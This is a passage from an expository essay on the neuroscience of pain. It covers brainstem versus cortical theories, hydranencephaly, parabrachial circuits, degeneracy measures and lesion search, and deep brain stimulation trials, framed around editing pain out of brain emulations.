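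All three explanations may apply to the same patient, with surviving routes carrying the signals, sensitised neurons amplifying them, and weakened inhibition letting more of them through. An emulation that copied the brain's ability to change would presumably respond the same way. Deleting an emulated person's spinothalamic tract might relieve their pain for several months, followed by a new pain in the other hip. Lost inhibition would be a problem even if the programmer prevented all learning, because it doesn't require new connections.

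### What a decisive study would need

To show that a region is necessary for pain, researchers would have to remove all of it on both sides of the brain and confirm with scans or an autopsy that none was left. They would need to measure both continuing pain and pain from a burn or pinprick, since the patients in Lyon suffered from continuing pain even though they had become less sensitive to burns and pinpricks. They would also have to ask about intensity and unpleasantness separately, before the operation and for years after it, and count the patients who died or dropped out. Some patients would need a sham operation, because expecting relief can reduce pain.

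None of the studies described here comes close to this, which would be unethical in healthy volunteers and hard to justify in patients. The patients with the strongest reason to accept a large lesion are usually dying, so researchers can't follow them for years, and patients with many years to live have the most to lose if the operation causes a new pain.

Showing that a region is unnecessary for pain is easier, because it takes only one patient who has certainly lost the whole region on both sides and still feels pain. Feinstein's patient comes close to this for the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala together.

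## Whether pain needs the cortex

Feinstein's patient still had most of his cortex. Some researchers think the brainstem can produce pain without the cortex, so a person could lose nearly all of their cortex and still feel pain. Others think that an animal without a cortex, or a system built like one, has nociception but not pain. Silencing enough of an emulated animal's cortex would end its pain if pain depends on the cortex, but if the brainstem can produce pain, the animal might go on suffering even after a programmer deleted its whole cortex.

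### Consciousness from the brainstem

Wilder Penfield stimulated the cortex of awake patients and, to treat their epilepsy, cut out large pieces of it while they talked to him. In 1954 he and Herbert Jasper reported, based on 750 such operations, that patients stayed conscious while he removed the tissue. Patients who had a whole hemisphere removed lost particular abilities but not consciousness. Penfield and Jasper concluded that a system in the upper brainstem completes the brain's integration, normally by using the cortex.

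In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker (2007) goes further and argues that this system can support a simple form of consciousness by itself. An animal has to keep deciding what to do next, and a good decision depends on its needs, its surroundings and the position of its body. Merker proposes that structures at the top of the brainstem combine this information. The hypothalamus and periaqueductal grey signal the animal's needs, the superior colliculus (a layered structure in the roof of the midbrain) maps its surroundings, and the substantia nigra passes on information about possible actions. On his account, these structures together simulate a body moving through a world under the influence of feelings, and an animal with such a simulation is conscious.

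Merker uses breathing to explain why some bodily states become conscious and others don't. People breathe without noticing until something blocks the airway, and then they panic, because they have to act. Pain fits this account well. A burn is urgent, has a definite location, and calls for movement. An animal doesn't need to be clever to benefit from feeling pain, so he expects pain to have appeared early in evolution.

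But even if the brainstem combines needs, surroundings and actions, it doesn't follow that combining them feels like something. Merker thinks a jellyfish can steer by its senses without feeling anything. His theory therefore depends heavily on what animals and people can do without a cortex.

### Rats and children without a cortex

Merker reports that after rats recover from having their neocortex and cingulate gyrus removed, a casual observer would not notice anything wrong with them in an ordinary cage. They groom, climb, swim, play and defend themselves. Females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise pups, and rats without a cortex do as well as normal rats on a number of learning tests.

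Some children are born with fluid in place of most of their cerebral hemispheres, a condition called hydranencephaly. *Unveiling what is absent within* puts its frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 births. According to *A rare variation of hydranencephaly*, the most common explanation is that a blockage of the main arteries to the front of the brain destroys the hemispheres before birth. The brainstem and thalamus usually survive. Many of the children die within months, but some live for years or decades.

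Children with hydranencephaly are missing most of their cerebral cortex. Merker joined an internet group for their parents and carers and read more than 26,000 of its messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families. He describes children who laughed when a familiar adult played with them, preferred particular toys and tunes, and cried or arched their backs when they disliked something. Some had learned to turn on a favourite toy with a switch. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues had examined four such children in 1999 and judged all of them conscious by ordinary clinical standards.

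The parents also described doctors who were surprised when asked for pain relief for a child crying during an invasive procedure. If Merker is right, withholding pain relief from such a child is a serious mistake.

A week of observation and a collection of messages from devoted parents are weak evidence, as Merker partly acknowledges by calling his account preliminary. The children also usually keep some cortex, though Merker replies that it is in the wrong place to explain what they do. Part of the visual cortex often survives and the auditory cortex rarely does, yet the children generally hear better than they see. Damage to the optic nerves could explain the poor sight, but a missing auditory cortex is unlikely to explain the good hearing. His reply is weaker for emotion, because the surviving tissue can include cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, close to the anterior cingulate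 cortex.

The case of a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper studied in the 1920s avoids this problem. An autopsy found that she had no brain tissue above the level of the thalamus and that her thalamus did not work. She could smile, which shows that the human brainstem can produce a smile, but it doesn't show that she felt pleased.

### What kind of consciousness

*Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007), one of the replies published with Merker's article, objects that neither these children nor decorticate rats do anything that seems to require reflective consciousness. This hardly matters for pain, since a baby with colic feels pain but presumably does not reflect on it.

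Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, makes a more serious objection. He accepts that the brainstem keeps an animal awake, but thinks that experience requires the thalamus and cortex working together. There is some support for this in adults, because massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically leaves them in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness. Merker answers that the damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex.

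If he is right about that, it may also explain why the children do better. Their brainstems lost the cortex before they could come to rely on it. An emulated adult whose cortex a programmer deleted would be more like the adult patients, so the children tell us less about that case than they seem to. (The programmer could, however, replace the lost signals with artificial ones, which no doctor can do.)

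*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggests a test that doesn't depend on waking behaviour. If the children's sleep has phases that differ in the way dreaming and dreamless sleep do, that would be some evidence that they have experiences. But brainstem circuits drive much of that cycle, so a child who never dreamed might still show these phases.

### Key's argument for the cortex

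The neuroscientist Brian Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, begins by describing how much an animal can do without feeling anything. People whose spinal cords are completely severed still pull a leg away from a harmful stimulus to the foot, though they can't feel it. More elaborate protective behaviour can continue after decerebration, an operation that cuts the brainstem off from the forebrain. Decerebrate rats still shake and lick a paw injected with formalin, an irritant, and keep it off the floor.

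Key does not think these decerebrate rats are in pain. Morphine reduces the licking and shaking in intact rats but not in decerebrate ones. He infers that morphine works by changing an experience in the forebrain. Putting morphine directly into parts of a rat's cortex, including the insula, also reduces the behaviour.

Morphine might instead act in the forebrain, making it send inhibitory signals down to the brainstem and spinal cord. Cutting that route would stop the drug from working whether or not the brainstem produced the pain. The operation also disconnects the thalamus and hypothalamus along with the cortex, which may resolve an apparent conflict. Key cites work in which decerebrate rats failed to learn to avoid electric shocks, while Merker cites rats that learned an avoidance task after losing the cortex and everything else in the cerebral hemispheres. Merker's rats still had a thalamus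 and hypothalamus connected to the brainstem. The hypothalamus is part of Merker's system, so the decerebrate rats had lost part of what he thinks consciousness needs.

Key thinks that to feel pain, a brain needs separate sensory regions, some with maps of the body or the outside world, and several layers of neurons. It also needs narrow columns of neurons that process signals across the layers, and strong local and long-range connections that carry activity both forward and back. Structures that work in the same way would also do. Key thinks that birds, which have no layered cortex like a mammal's, have close enough equivalents in their forebrains, but that fish do not.

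Key supports this with experiments on fish. Goldfish without a forebrain still escape from an electric shock, and other fish without one flee a net as nimbly as before. Fish that have lost a tail fin keep swimming against a current, although an animal in pain should rest the injured part. He concludes that circuits below the forebrain produce the escape behaviour as a reflex.

The removal experiments can't support this conclusion by themselves. They show that a fish can escape without a forebrain, which is what Merker would expect if fish feel pain in the midbrain. Key considers that possibility and rejects it because the fish midbrain lacks the looping long-range connections that he thinks consciousness requires. His argument therefore depends on a requirement he takes largely from research on mammals, much of it on human vision. That research may show how people come to see a face, but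 it doesn't show that every kind of experience needs the same wiring.

Other researchers accept Key's emphasis on the forebrain but think fish meet his standard. *Fish welfare in a changing world* (2026) argues that a fish that has learned to fear a light that predicts a shock is anticipating something unpleasant, and that this depends on part of its forebrain. Key's sources also report that fish without a forebrain learn such links more slowly. *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* quotes a European Food Safety Authority panel that found evidence for assuming some fish species have brain structures "potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear".

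The evidence from people is also mixed. Stimulating the posterior insula or operculum can cause pain, which supports a role for the cortex, but the patients in those studies had working brainstems. In a commentary on Merker's article, the paediatrician K. J. S. Anand points out that destroying or stimulating the somatosensory cortex does not alter adults' pain, while doing the same to the thalamus does. This comparison leaves out the insula and operculum. His argument about newborn babies, whom surgeons used to operate on without adequate anaesthesia, is stronger. A developing brain may produce pain with different structures from an adult's, so an immature cortex is not good evidence that a baby feels nothing.

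### The parabrachial complex

Much of the recent work on pain below the cortex concerns the parabrachial complex, the part of the pons that acts as a general alarm. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* cites an estimate that in cats 6,000 spinal neurons send fibres there, compared with 1,500 for the spinothalamic tract. Van Strien and Hollmann describe how the complex can also trigger an escape through the reticular formation without help from higher regions.

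In 2025 *Nature* published *A Parabrachial Hub for Need-State Control of Enduring Pain*, a study in mice led by the University of Pennsylvania with researchers from the University of Pittsburgh. According to Penn Today, it grew out of Nicholas Betley's observation that hunger could dampen lasting pain. His team used calcium imaging to record parabrachial neurons that carry the Y1 receptor for the signalling molecule neuropeptide Y. These neurons responded briefly to acute pain but kept firing steadily during lasting pain, even when the outward signs had faded. Hunger, thirst and fear all reduced their activity. This makes sense because an injured animal must sometimes find water or flee a predator.

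The steady firing might be part of the pain itself, or a signal that the amygdala and cortex turn into pain. The mice had intact brains, so the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it identifies a place where an intervention might work in either case. The University of Pittsburgh Health Sciences' *Nature's Own 'Off Switch' for Chronic Pain* (2025) describes the Y1 neurons as "scattered throughout" the parabrachial nucleus, so an emulator would need to silence them individually rather than delete the region. No one yet knows whether the finding can be turned into a switch for patients' pain.

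Other experiments suggest that pain is unlikely to have a single switch. *Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain* describes parabrachial cells that barely respond to heat in healthy mice but make mice more sensitive to heat after inflammation or nerve injury. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, found a separate group that makes mice lose interest in food. Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Differential utilization of PACAP and glutamate in parabrachial neurons*, blocked two of the chemical signals that parabrachial neurons use and found that blocking each one affected a different mixture of responses to injury and stress.

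Besides relieving pain, silencing the whole parabrachial complex would affect breathing, temperature and wakefulness, which it helps to control. In awake mice, its activity rises just before the pupils widen, and suppressing that activity reduces arousal (*Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain*). A mouse that stopped guarding its paw might therefore be drowsy rather than free of pain.

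### Two emulations

Suppose a programmer emulates only a person's cortex and writes a simple program to stand in for the rest of the brain. Many researchers think the brainstem contributes to consciousness by keeping the cortex active. If so, the program could supply that activation, and the emulated cortex might feel pain whenever it received suitable signals. Memories and habits from a lifetime of chronic pain might even be enough without such signals. On Merker's view, consciousness requires the brainstem, so the emulation probably couldn't suffer. The programmer couldn't settle this by asking, because if the program turned activity in the speech areas into words, the emulation might say "my back hurts" whether or not it felt pain.

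In the reverse case, the programmer emulates a whole brain and deletes the insula, operculum, cingulate and somatosensory cortices but leaves the brainstem intact. If Key is right, and no other part of the cortex can take over, the emulated person feels no pain. If Merker is right, a burn could still cause a crude kind of pain, because the parabrachial complex, periaqueductal grey and superior colliculus would still respond to it.

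It is unclear whether a person whose cortical pain areas had been deleted would report any pain that remained. Merker thinks that in an intact adult, nearly everything in consciousness comes from the cortex and thalamus, and that the midbrain contributes so little that we might not detect it. Deleting the cortical pain areas might let the person notice the midbrain's pain, or the remaining sights and thoughts might still mask it. If Key is wrong that pain needs the cortex, an emulator who relied on his view could leave someone grimacing and pulling away from pain they couldn't describe.

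Someone running an emulation who was unsure whether pain needs the cortex could silence nociceptive signals before they reach either the parabrachial complex or the thalamus. Silencing them would prevent pain from a burn under either theory, but might do nothing for pain that the brain generates without those signals.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

More observations of behaviour won't settle whether pain needs the cortex. Merker writes that behaviour can never ultimately show whether a creature is conscious, and that we have to know whether it has a working neural mechanism for consciousness. Key would agree, but he and Merker disagree about what that mechanism is. If a child with hydranencephaly learned to press a button for a painkiller, Merker would count it as strong evidence of pain, but Key could still call it learning without feeling.

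The most useful evidence would come from people who can report their experiences. Key notes that some disorders disrupt the layers of the cortex and impair brain function. If people with badly disrupted layers could describe ordinary pain, at least one item on his list would be unnecessary for pain. Merker predicts that one conscious content can't replace another without the midbrain system centred on the superior colliculus. Researchers could test this in an emulation of a person by holding that system's activity fixed, changing only the activity of the cortex, and asking whether a pain had started or stopped. A reliable yes would be strong evidence against Merker's prediction.

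If the person noticed no change, that would fit Merker's theory, but holding the midbrain fixed might only have stopped the person from attending or answering. To check, the emulator could repeat the experiment with a sound or a colour. Neither experiment could test a brain without a cortex, because the person needs the cortex to understand the question.

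## Degeneracy and redundancy: why removing one part may not remove the function

The cortex and the brainstem might each be able to produce pain alone, contrary to the assumption in the dispute over the cortex that pain comes from only one of them. If so, silencing either one would leave the pain that the other produces.

Many other brain functions pose the same problem. In *Entangled brains and the experience of pains*, the philosopher Valerie Gray Hardcastle compares pain with navigation. In the 1970s researchers found neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular place, and some thought they had found the brain's navigation centre. Researchers have since found neurons that carry navigational information in the cortex, the cerebellum and the brainstem. Most of these respond to several things at once, such as head direction, movement and location. Hardcastle argues that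 it is normal for many regions to contribute to a function without any one of them being necessary or sufficient for it, so the lack of a pain centre does not mean that pain has no basis in the brain.

### Copies and substitutes

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, define degeneracy as "the ability of elements that are structurally different to perform the same function". In redundancy, the elements that perform the same function are identical. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, add "or yield the same output" to the definition of degeneracy. Their examples include the genetic code, in which different triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. James Whitacre's review *Degeneracy* (2010) gives jellyfish as an example of redundancy, because they have many pacemaker neurons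 that all generate the rhythm for swimming.

Identical parts do the same thing in all circumstances, but different parts usually share only some functions. Two different pain circuits might both make a burn hurt, while only one of them could sustain phantom pain. If researchers silenced that circuit in an emulation and tested the result with a burn, the burn would still hurt and the edit would seem to have had no effect, even though it had ended the phantom pain.

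Copies are also easier to silence than substitutes. A drug that blocks one copy should block them all, and a program that can recognise one copy can search the model for the rest. A structurally different substitute may lack the features that the drug or program relies on.

### Measuring degeneracy

Tononi and colleagues wanted a number for how degenerate a system is. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It depends on entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. If A can be in several states, each with a probability p, its entropy is

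H(A) = −Σ p log₂ p,

so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between A and an output O is

MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O),

where H(A, O) is the entropy of the two taken together. If A has no connection with O, the result is zero.

Mutual information can't show whether A affects O or the other way round. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into chosen parts of the system and measure how much information those parts then share with the output. Let X be a system of n parts. For each size k from 1 to n, one perturbs every group of k parts separately, measures its mutual information with the output, and averages the results. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, write the degeneracy D as

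D = Σ [average MI(group of k parts; O) − (k/n) × MI(X; O)],

where the sum runs over all values of k. The term with k/n is what a group of that size would share with the output if information grew in proportion to the number of parts. D is high when small groups have much more influence than their size suggests.

In a toy circuit with three routes, A, B and C, pain is on whenever at least one route is on. Perturbing a route means turning it on or off at random with equal probability, while unperturbed routes stay off.

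| Routes perturbed | Average information shared with pain (bits) | Proportional share (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |

With one route perturbed, pain matches that route's state, so the two share one bit. With all three perturbed, pain is on seven times out of eight and varies little, so it shares less information with them. The differences add up to a degeneracy of 1.27 bits. If each route controlled a separate output instead, one, two and three routes would share 1, 2 and 3 bits with the outputs, in proportion to their number, and D would be zero.

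The formula doesn't depend on what the parts are made of, so three copies of the same neuron, wired like the toy circuit, would also score 1.27. Tononi and colleagues found in simulations that degeneracy is highest when many parts can affect the output in similar ways and also independently, which copies can't do. But an emulator who wanted to know whether two pain circuits were copies or substitutes would still have to look at their structure.

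The measure is also impractical for anything the size of a brain. In *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (2011), Albert, DasGupta and colleagues point out that a network of 100 nodes can be divided in two in more than 10³⁰ ways. Kocaoglu and Alexander used networks of ten nodes and estimated that accurate results for 100 nodes would require simulating about 10³⁰ time steps.

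They also found that the measure can mislead. When they cut connections in networks that followed fixed logical rules, measured degeneracy rose, although the cuts should have left fewer ways to produce the output. A node without connections stays in one state permanently, and the measure can't distinguish a constant output that is robust from one that is dead. When they gave every node a small chance of changing state at random, cutting connections lowered the score.

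*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) defines both terms differently from Tononi. Degeneracy is the uncertainty in a brain's beliefs about what caused its sensations, and redundancy is how much the brain has to change its prior beliefs to form them. The paper's scores therefore can't be compared with Tononi's.

### Three routes and seven lesions

The toy circuit also shows how degeneracy defeats the usual lesion experiment. Suppose something keeps routes A, B and C all on. Removing any one or two of them leaves at least one working, so the pain ends only when all three are removed. An experimenter who tested all three single lesions and all three double lesions would have six failures and no sign of being close to success.

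Stimulating the routes would give the opposite impression, since each can cause pain without the others. No single route is necessary, but at least one must work for pain to occur. Engineers call a group like A, B and C a minimal cut set, because removing the whole group stops the function but removing only part of it does not.

In a real brain, pain would probably fade gradually. Suppose a person's pain equals the activity of whichever route is strongest, and the activities are 6 in A, 5 in B and 2 in C. Removing only B changes nothing, and removing only A lowers the pain from 6 to 5. Removing both lowers it to 2, a drop of 4, which is more than the sum of the separate drops. Researchers call this kind of result superadditive, and Sajid and colleagues attribute it to degeneracy. An experiment that removes only B would find that it contributes nothing, because B's contribution appears only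 when A is gone.

Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explain why the two standard methods of studying the human brain miss degenerate systems. If a healthy person uses more than one sufficient system at once, a scan shows them all active but doesn't show that one would be enough. A patient who has lost only one of them may perform normally, and the researcher may conclude that the lost system had no role.

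They propose alternating between scans and lesion studies. Researchers first scan healthy people to find which areas they activate during a task. Next, they scan patients who have lost some of those areas but can still do the task, to see which areas these patients use instead. This identifies a second system, and researchers then look for patients who have lost both. If those patients can't do the task, the two systems were substitutes for each other. If they still can, at least one more system can support the task.

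*Delineating Necessary and Sufficient Neural Systems with Functional Imaging Studies* (Price, Mummery and Moore, 1999) illustrated part of this approach with judgements about whether words are similar in meaning. Healthy people activate left temporal, parietal and inferior frontal areas when they make such judgements. Damage to the temporal and parietal areas impairs people's grasp of meaning. Studying patients who have lost the frontal area would test whether it is also needed.

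Researchers could use the same method with Feinstein's patient, who still felt pain after losing much of his insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala. Scanning him while something hurt would show which surviving regions responded. Some might respond only because the pain was salient, but his scan would be a better guide to what else an emulator had to silence than a healthy person's, which would also show activity in the regions he had lost.

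People may also differ in which system they use. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (Noppeney, Friston and Price, 2004) distinguishes two cases. In one, a single brain contains several systems that are each sufficient for a function, and some may stay latent until others fail. In the other, each person has only one sufficient system, but not everyone has the same one. In the second case, the same lesion would end the function in some people and leave it intact in others, and averaging the results would wrongly suggest that the region was partly responsible in everyone. Someone who found the right edit to switch off pain in one person's emulation might have to start again with the next person's. Lee's two volunteers with fibromyalgia, whose formulas for estimating pain from brain activity did not work for each other, may have differed in this way.

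### How the search grows

An emulator who doesn't know the routes has to find them by testing lesions. With 20 candidate regions, there are 20 single lesions, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets in all. Petre and colleagues divided the brain into 486 regions, which gives 117,855 pairs and about 19 million triples. If each test took an hour, the 190 pairs would take about eight days and the million subsets about 120 years. Running many copies of an emulation in parallel would save time, but every copy would have to be in a condition that normally hurts.

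A much faster method works if removing more regions never brings pain back. The emulator removes all 20 regions, confirms that the pain has gone, then restores them one at a time. It removes a region again only if restoring it brings the pain back. After 20 steps, the regions still missing form a minimal cut set. In the toy circuit, these would be A, B and C.

This shortcut has two weaknesses. First, removing more can bring pain back. Brown-Séquard restored pain in animals with a second cut to the spinal cord, and strokes in the thalamus can cause pain. Second, someone missing 20 brain regions, possibly including those needed for speech and attention, might be unable to report pain, so the emulator could not be sure that the person started without it. If the first region restored were one the person needed to speak, pain that had been there all along would seem to begin when that region returned.

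### Targets that many regions share

A function that depends on many regions may still have a single point of failure. If the three routes in the toy circuit could cause pain only by activating a fourth part, removing that part alone would end the pain. Pain input from the body has a similar bottleneck. Nociceptors are spread through the whole skin, but they need the channel Nav1.7, and people who lack it feel no pain from burns anywhere. Surgeons have not found an equivalent in the brain, though they have operated on only a few places. A bottleneck for pain might also carry other signals, as the reticular formation does.

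The relevant neurons may also share a cell type. Morphine works in many parts of the nervous system at once because neurons in all of them carry the same receptor. In an emulation, a single instruction could hold the activity of every neuron with a given receptor at zero. The emulator would then search through cell types and combinations of cell types, without needing to know which regions the neurons were in.

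The most unusual target is a pattern. Suppose pain depends on a weighted sum of activity in many regions, as in the multivariate signatures. Write the activities as a list x and the weights as a list w, and let w·x be the sum of each weight multiplied by its activity. One can then subtract just enough of the pattern w to bring the sum to zero:

x′ = x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] × w.

If three regions have activities x of 5, 3 and 2, and weights w of 2, 1 and −2, the weighted sum w·x is 10 + 3 − 4 = 9. Since w·w is also 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, the program subtracts w once. The new activities are 3, 2 and 4, and their weighted sum is 6 + 2 − 8 = 0. Every region is still active, and the third is more active than before. No smaller change to the activities would bring the sum to zero, so in this sense the edit disturbs the brain as little as possible.

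The edit works only if the brain uses the same weights as the fitted formula. Suppose the person's pain actually depends on weights of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2. Before the edit, these give 3 + 3.6 + 2.4 = 9, the same total as the fitted formula. After the edit, they give 1.8 + 2.4 + 4.8, which is still 9. The monitor shows no pain, but the person feels as much as before.

The original data could not have revealed this error. If pain always raised the three regions in the proportion 5 to 3 to 2, the two sets of weights would agree on every scan, at every level of pain. They disagree only when the program pushes the activity to 3, 2 and 4, a state no scan had recorded. If v stands for the weights the brain uses, the subtraction changes the person's pain by −(w·x)(v·w)/(w·w). The edit gives little relief if v and w match poorly, and it makes the pain worse if v·w is negative.

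An emulator could reduce the risk by raising and lowering activity in each region independently and asking the person how the pain changed. This would separate weights that are hard to tell apart during ordinary pain. But the emulated person would have to go through many painful trials, and the method would not help if the pain depended on activity in a more complicated way than a weighted sum.

### Circuits that recover

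Real circuits, unlike those described so far, respond when an experimenter alters them. Two of the clearest demonstrations come from studies of movement. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda and colleagues, 2016) describes mice trained to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait, and then lick left or right. During the wait, activity in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, depends on which way the mouse is about to lick. The researchers briefly silenced this area on one side of the brain during the wait. When the silencing stopped, the activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement.

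When they silenced both sides, the information about the planned movement did not come back, so the intact side had evidently been restoring the silenced one. After the researchers cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres, each side could still hold the plan on its own. This is closer to redundancy than to degeneracy because the two sides are nearly copies of each other, like the toy circuit with two routes instead of three. For an emulator, it means that subtracting a painful pattern once may achieve very little. Other regions may rebuild the pattern within a second, so the program would have to keep subtracting it.

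In the other experiment, Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues (2015) compared temporary silencing with permanent damage, in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. Rats that had learned a precise sequence of movements performed it badly when the researchers temporarily inactivated their motor cortex, but rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed recovered the skill without further training. In songbirds, temporarily silencing an area called Nif severely disrupted the birds' songs, but the songs recovered after permanent lesions to Nif.

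The researchers traced the discrepancy in the birds to HVC, an area that helps control song and receives signals from Nif. Silencing Nif suddenly deprived HVC of its usual input and disrupted its activity. After a lesion to Nif, both HVC's activity and the song returned to normal within days. So Nif was not necessary for a learned song, although the silencing experiment alone would have suggested that it was.

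Corder and colleagues silenced amygdala neurons in mice for as long as a dose of the drug lasted, and the mice stopped protecting their paws. Feinstein's patient had lost much of his amygdala decades earlier and still found pain distressing. People and mice may differ, or silencing the amygdala neurons may have temporarily disrupted the regions downstream, as silencing Nif did in the birds. In that case, the mice might have begun guarding their paws again after a week or two of continuous silencing.

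Pain can return months after a cordotomy, so an afternoon of testing would not be enough to show that an edit to an emulation had permanently removed pain. Running the edited copy through a year of simulated life would be a better test, but if the pain returned in the third month, the copy would suffer until somebody noticed.

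## Deep brain stimulation guided by decoded pain

A few patients already have a crude version of a program that keeps correcting painful brain activity. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place thin electrode wires in the brain and connect them to a battery in the chest, which sends pulses of current through them. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease. For some people with chronic pain, researchers have built closed-loop versions, which stimulate when recorded brain activity indicates severe pain. These devices are the nearest human test of whether one can control pain without knowing where it comes from.

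### Early relief that faded

Surgeons first concentrated on two targets. For neuropathic pain, which comes from damage to the nervous system, they usually stimulated the sensory nuclei of the thalamus. For nociceptive pain, which comes from injured or diseased tissue, they preferred the periaqueductal grey and the neighbouring periventricular grey. Stimulating this grey matter seems to work through the brain's own opioids. If so, it relieves pain by strengthening signals that suppress it, and the relief is not evidence that the pain originates in the grey matter.

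The review *Electromagnetic neuromodulation for chronic pain* summarises a meta-analysis of studies published between 1977 and 1997. In the long term, stimulation succeeded in 63 per cent of patients with nociceptive pain, but in only 47 per cent of those with pain caused by the loss of normal nerve signals, such as phantom pain. The success rate was 79 per cent when surgeons stimulated the grey matter alone and 87 per cent when they also stimulated the sensory thalamus or a nearby bundle of fibres. These figures may overstate how well stimulating the grey matter works, because surgeons tended to choose it for patients whose kind of pain was easier to treat.

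Some patients lost their relief over time. Medtronic, which makes the stimulators, ran two trials with 196 and 50 patients. Neither met the criterion for success, which was that at least half of the patients with implants had at least 50 per cent less pain after a year. According to Oman Observer's *Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, the US Food and Drug Administration had briefly approved the treatment for chronic pain about 40 years earlier, then withdrew approval because the results were inconsistent. Many of the early studies did not compare real stimulation with a sham.

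Later researchers stimulated areas linked with the emotional side of pain, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. *Deep brain stimulation of the ventral striatum/anterior limb of the internal capsule* sets out the reasoning in a plan for a trial with ten patients with pain after a stroke in the thalamus. Such a stroke usually destroys the sensory pathways for pain, so stimulating those pathways may be useless, but patients might still be less disabled if the pain bothered them less. The plan gave each patient three months of real stimulation and three of sham, with disability as the main measure of success. Researchers in São Paulo have since run a sham-controlled trial of stimulation in the posterior insula (Cunha, Dongyang and colleagues, in *Insula deep brain stimulation for refractory neuropathic pain treatment*).

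This long list of targets partly reflects how little surgeons know about where to stimulate. As Shirvalkar, Sellers and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic Pain*, surgeons treating Parkinson's disease gradually settled on good sites and mostly stopped testing patients with temporary electrodes first. They have not reached that point for pain.

Prasad Shirvalkar, a neurologist and pain doctor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and his colleagues blamed two features of the older treatment. According to *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, they thought surgeons had chosen sites that affect only one aspect of pain, such as sensation, and had stimulated continuously, whatever the brain was doing. The brain may adapt to a constant current. Shirvalkar wanted to stimulate only when the patient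 was in severe pain, so he needed a signal that rose and fell with chronic pain.

### Recording pain at home

In *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers* (2023), Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues looked for such a signal in four people, three with pain after a stroke and one with phantom limb pain. Surgeons implanted electrodes in the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets and takes part in judging rewards. Three patients had electrodes on both sides of the brain and one had them on one side.

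The patients then went home and, for 78 to 184 days, rated their pain several times a day while the implant recorded. This gave 89, 137, 234 and 452 usable pairs of recording and rating for the four patients. Pain averaged 7.8 out of 10, but it varied enough in every patient to make a noticeable difference to them.

The researchers measured the strength of brain waves at different frequencies in each 30-second recording and used formulas to predict the patient's pain rating from them. The formulas predicted exact intensity on the 0 to 10 scale badly, at times doing worse than guessing the patient's average every time. They were better at predicting whether the pain was above or below the patient's own median. Given one random recording from above the median and one from below, the best formula gave the more painful one a higher score 67, 85, 72 and 80 per cent of the time in the four patients.

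These are the best results from up to nine formulas per patient, each using a different combination of regions and sides, so they are probably a little optimistic. The researchers also fitted the formulas to the first 70 per cent of the recordings and tested them on the rest. The figure was close to 90 per cent in every patient except the one with the fewest recordings, so the signal had stayed much the same for months.

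The orbitofrontal cortex on the side opposite the pain was enough alone to classify the pain above chance in all four patients. But the brain waves that mattered most differed between patients, so a formula fitted to one would be a poor starting point for another. The anterior cingulate cortex was the best single region for predicting unpleasantness in the two patients who also rated it, which fits the hypnosis studies.

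Saal and colleagues later recorded from dozens of structures in each of six patients for several days. Their median result was 72 per cent, no better than Shirvalkar's from two regions. The comparison is loose because the patients and the length of recording differed, but it suggests that recording from more of the brain does not necessarily make decoding more accurate.

### Chronic pain and a hot probe

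The researchers also applied a hot probe at five temperatures to each of the four patients, both where the chronic pain was worst and at the same place on the other side of the body. The researchers could tell more painful from less painful heat in only two patients, only on the side with chronic pain, and only with formulas that included activity from the anterior cingulate cortex. The formula for chronic pain also worked for heat in only one patient, who had phantom pain and was the only one who had not had a stroke.

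The timing of the activity also differed. During severe chronic pain, the most informative brain waves stayed stronger or weaker than usual for about four seconds at a time. During painful heat, the changes lasted about half a second and came more often. Each heat recording lasted only three seconds, which limited how long a change could appear to last, but few changes came close to that limit.

Each patient had 13 to 25 usable heat trials per side, so the failures may simply be due to too little data. Still, the results suggest that an implant trained on heat pain might poorly detect the pain a patient wants relieved, much as brain-scan signatures seem less accurate in chronic pain.

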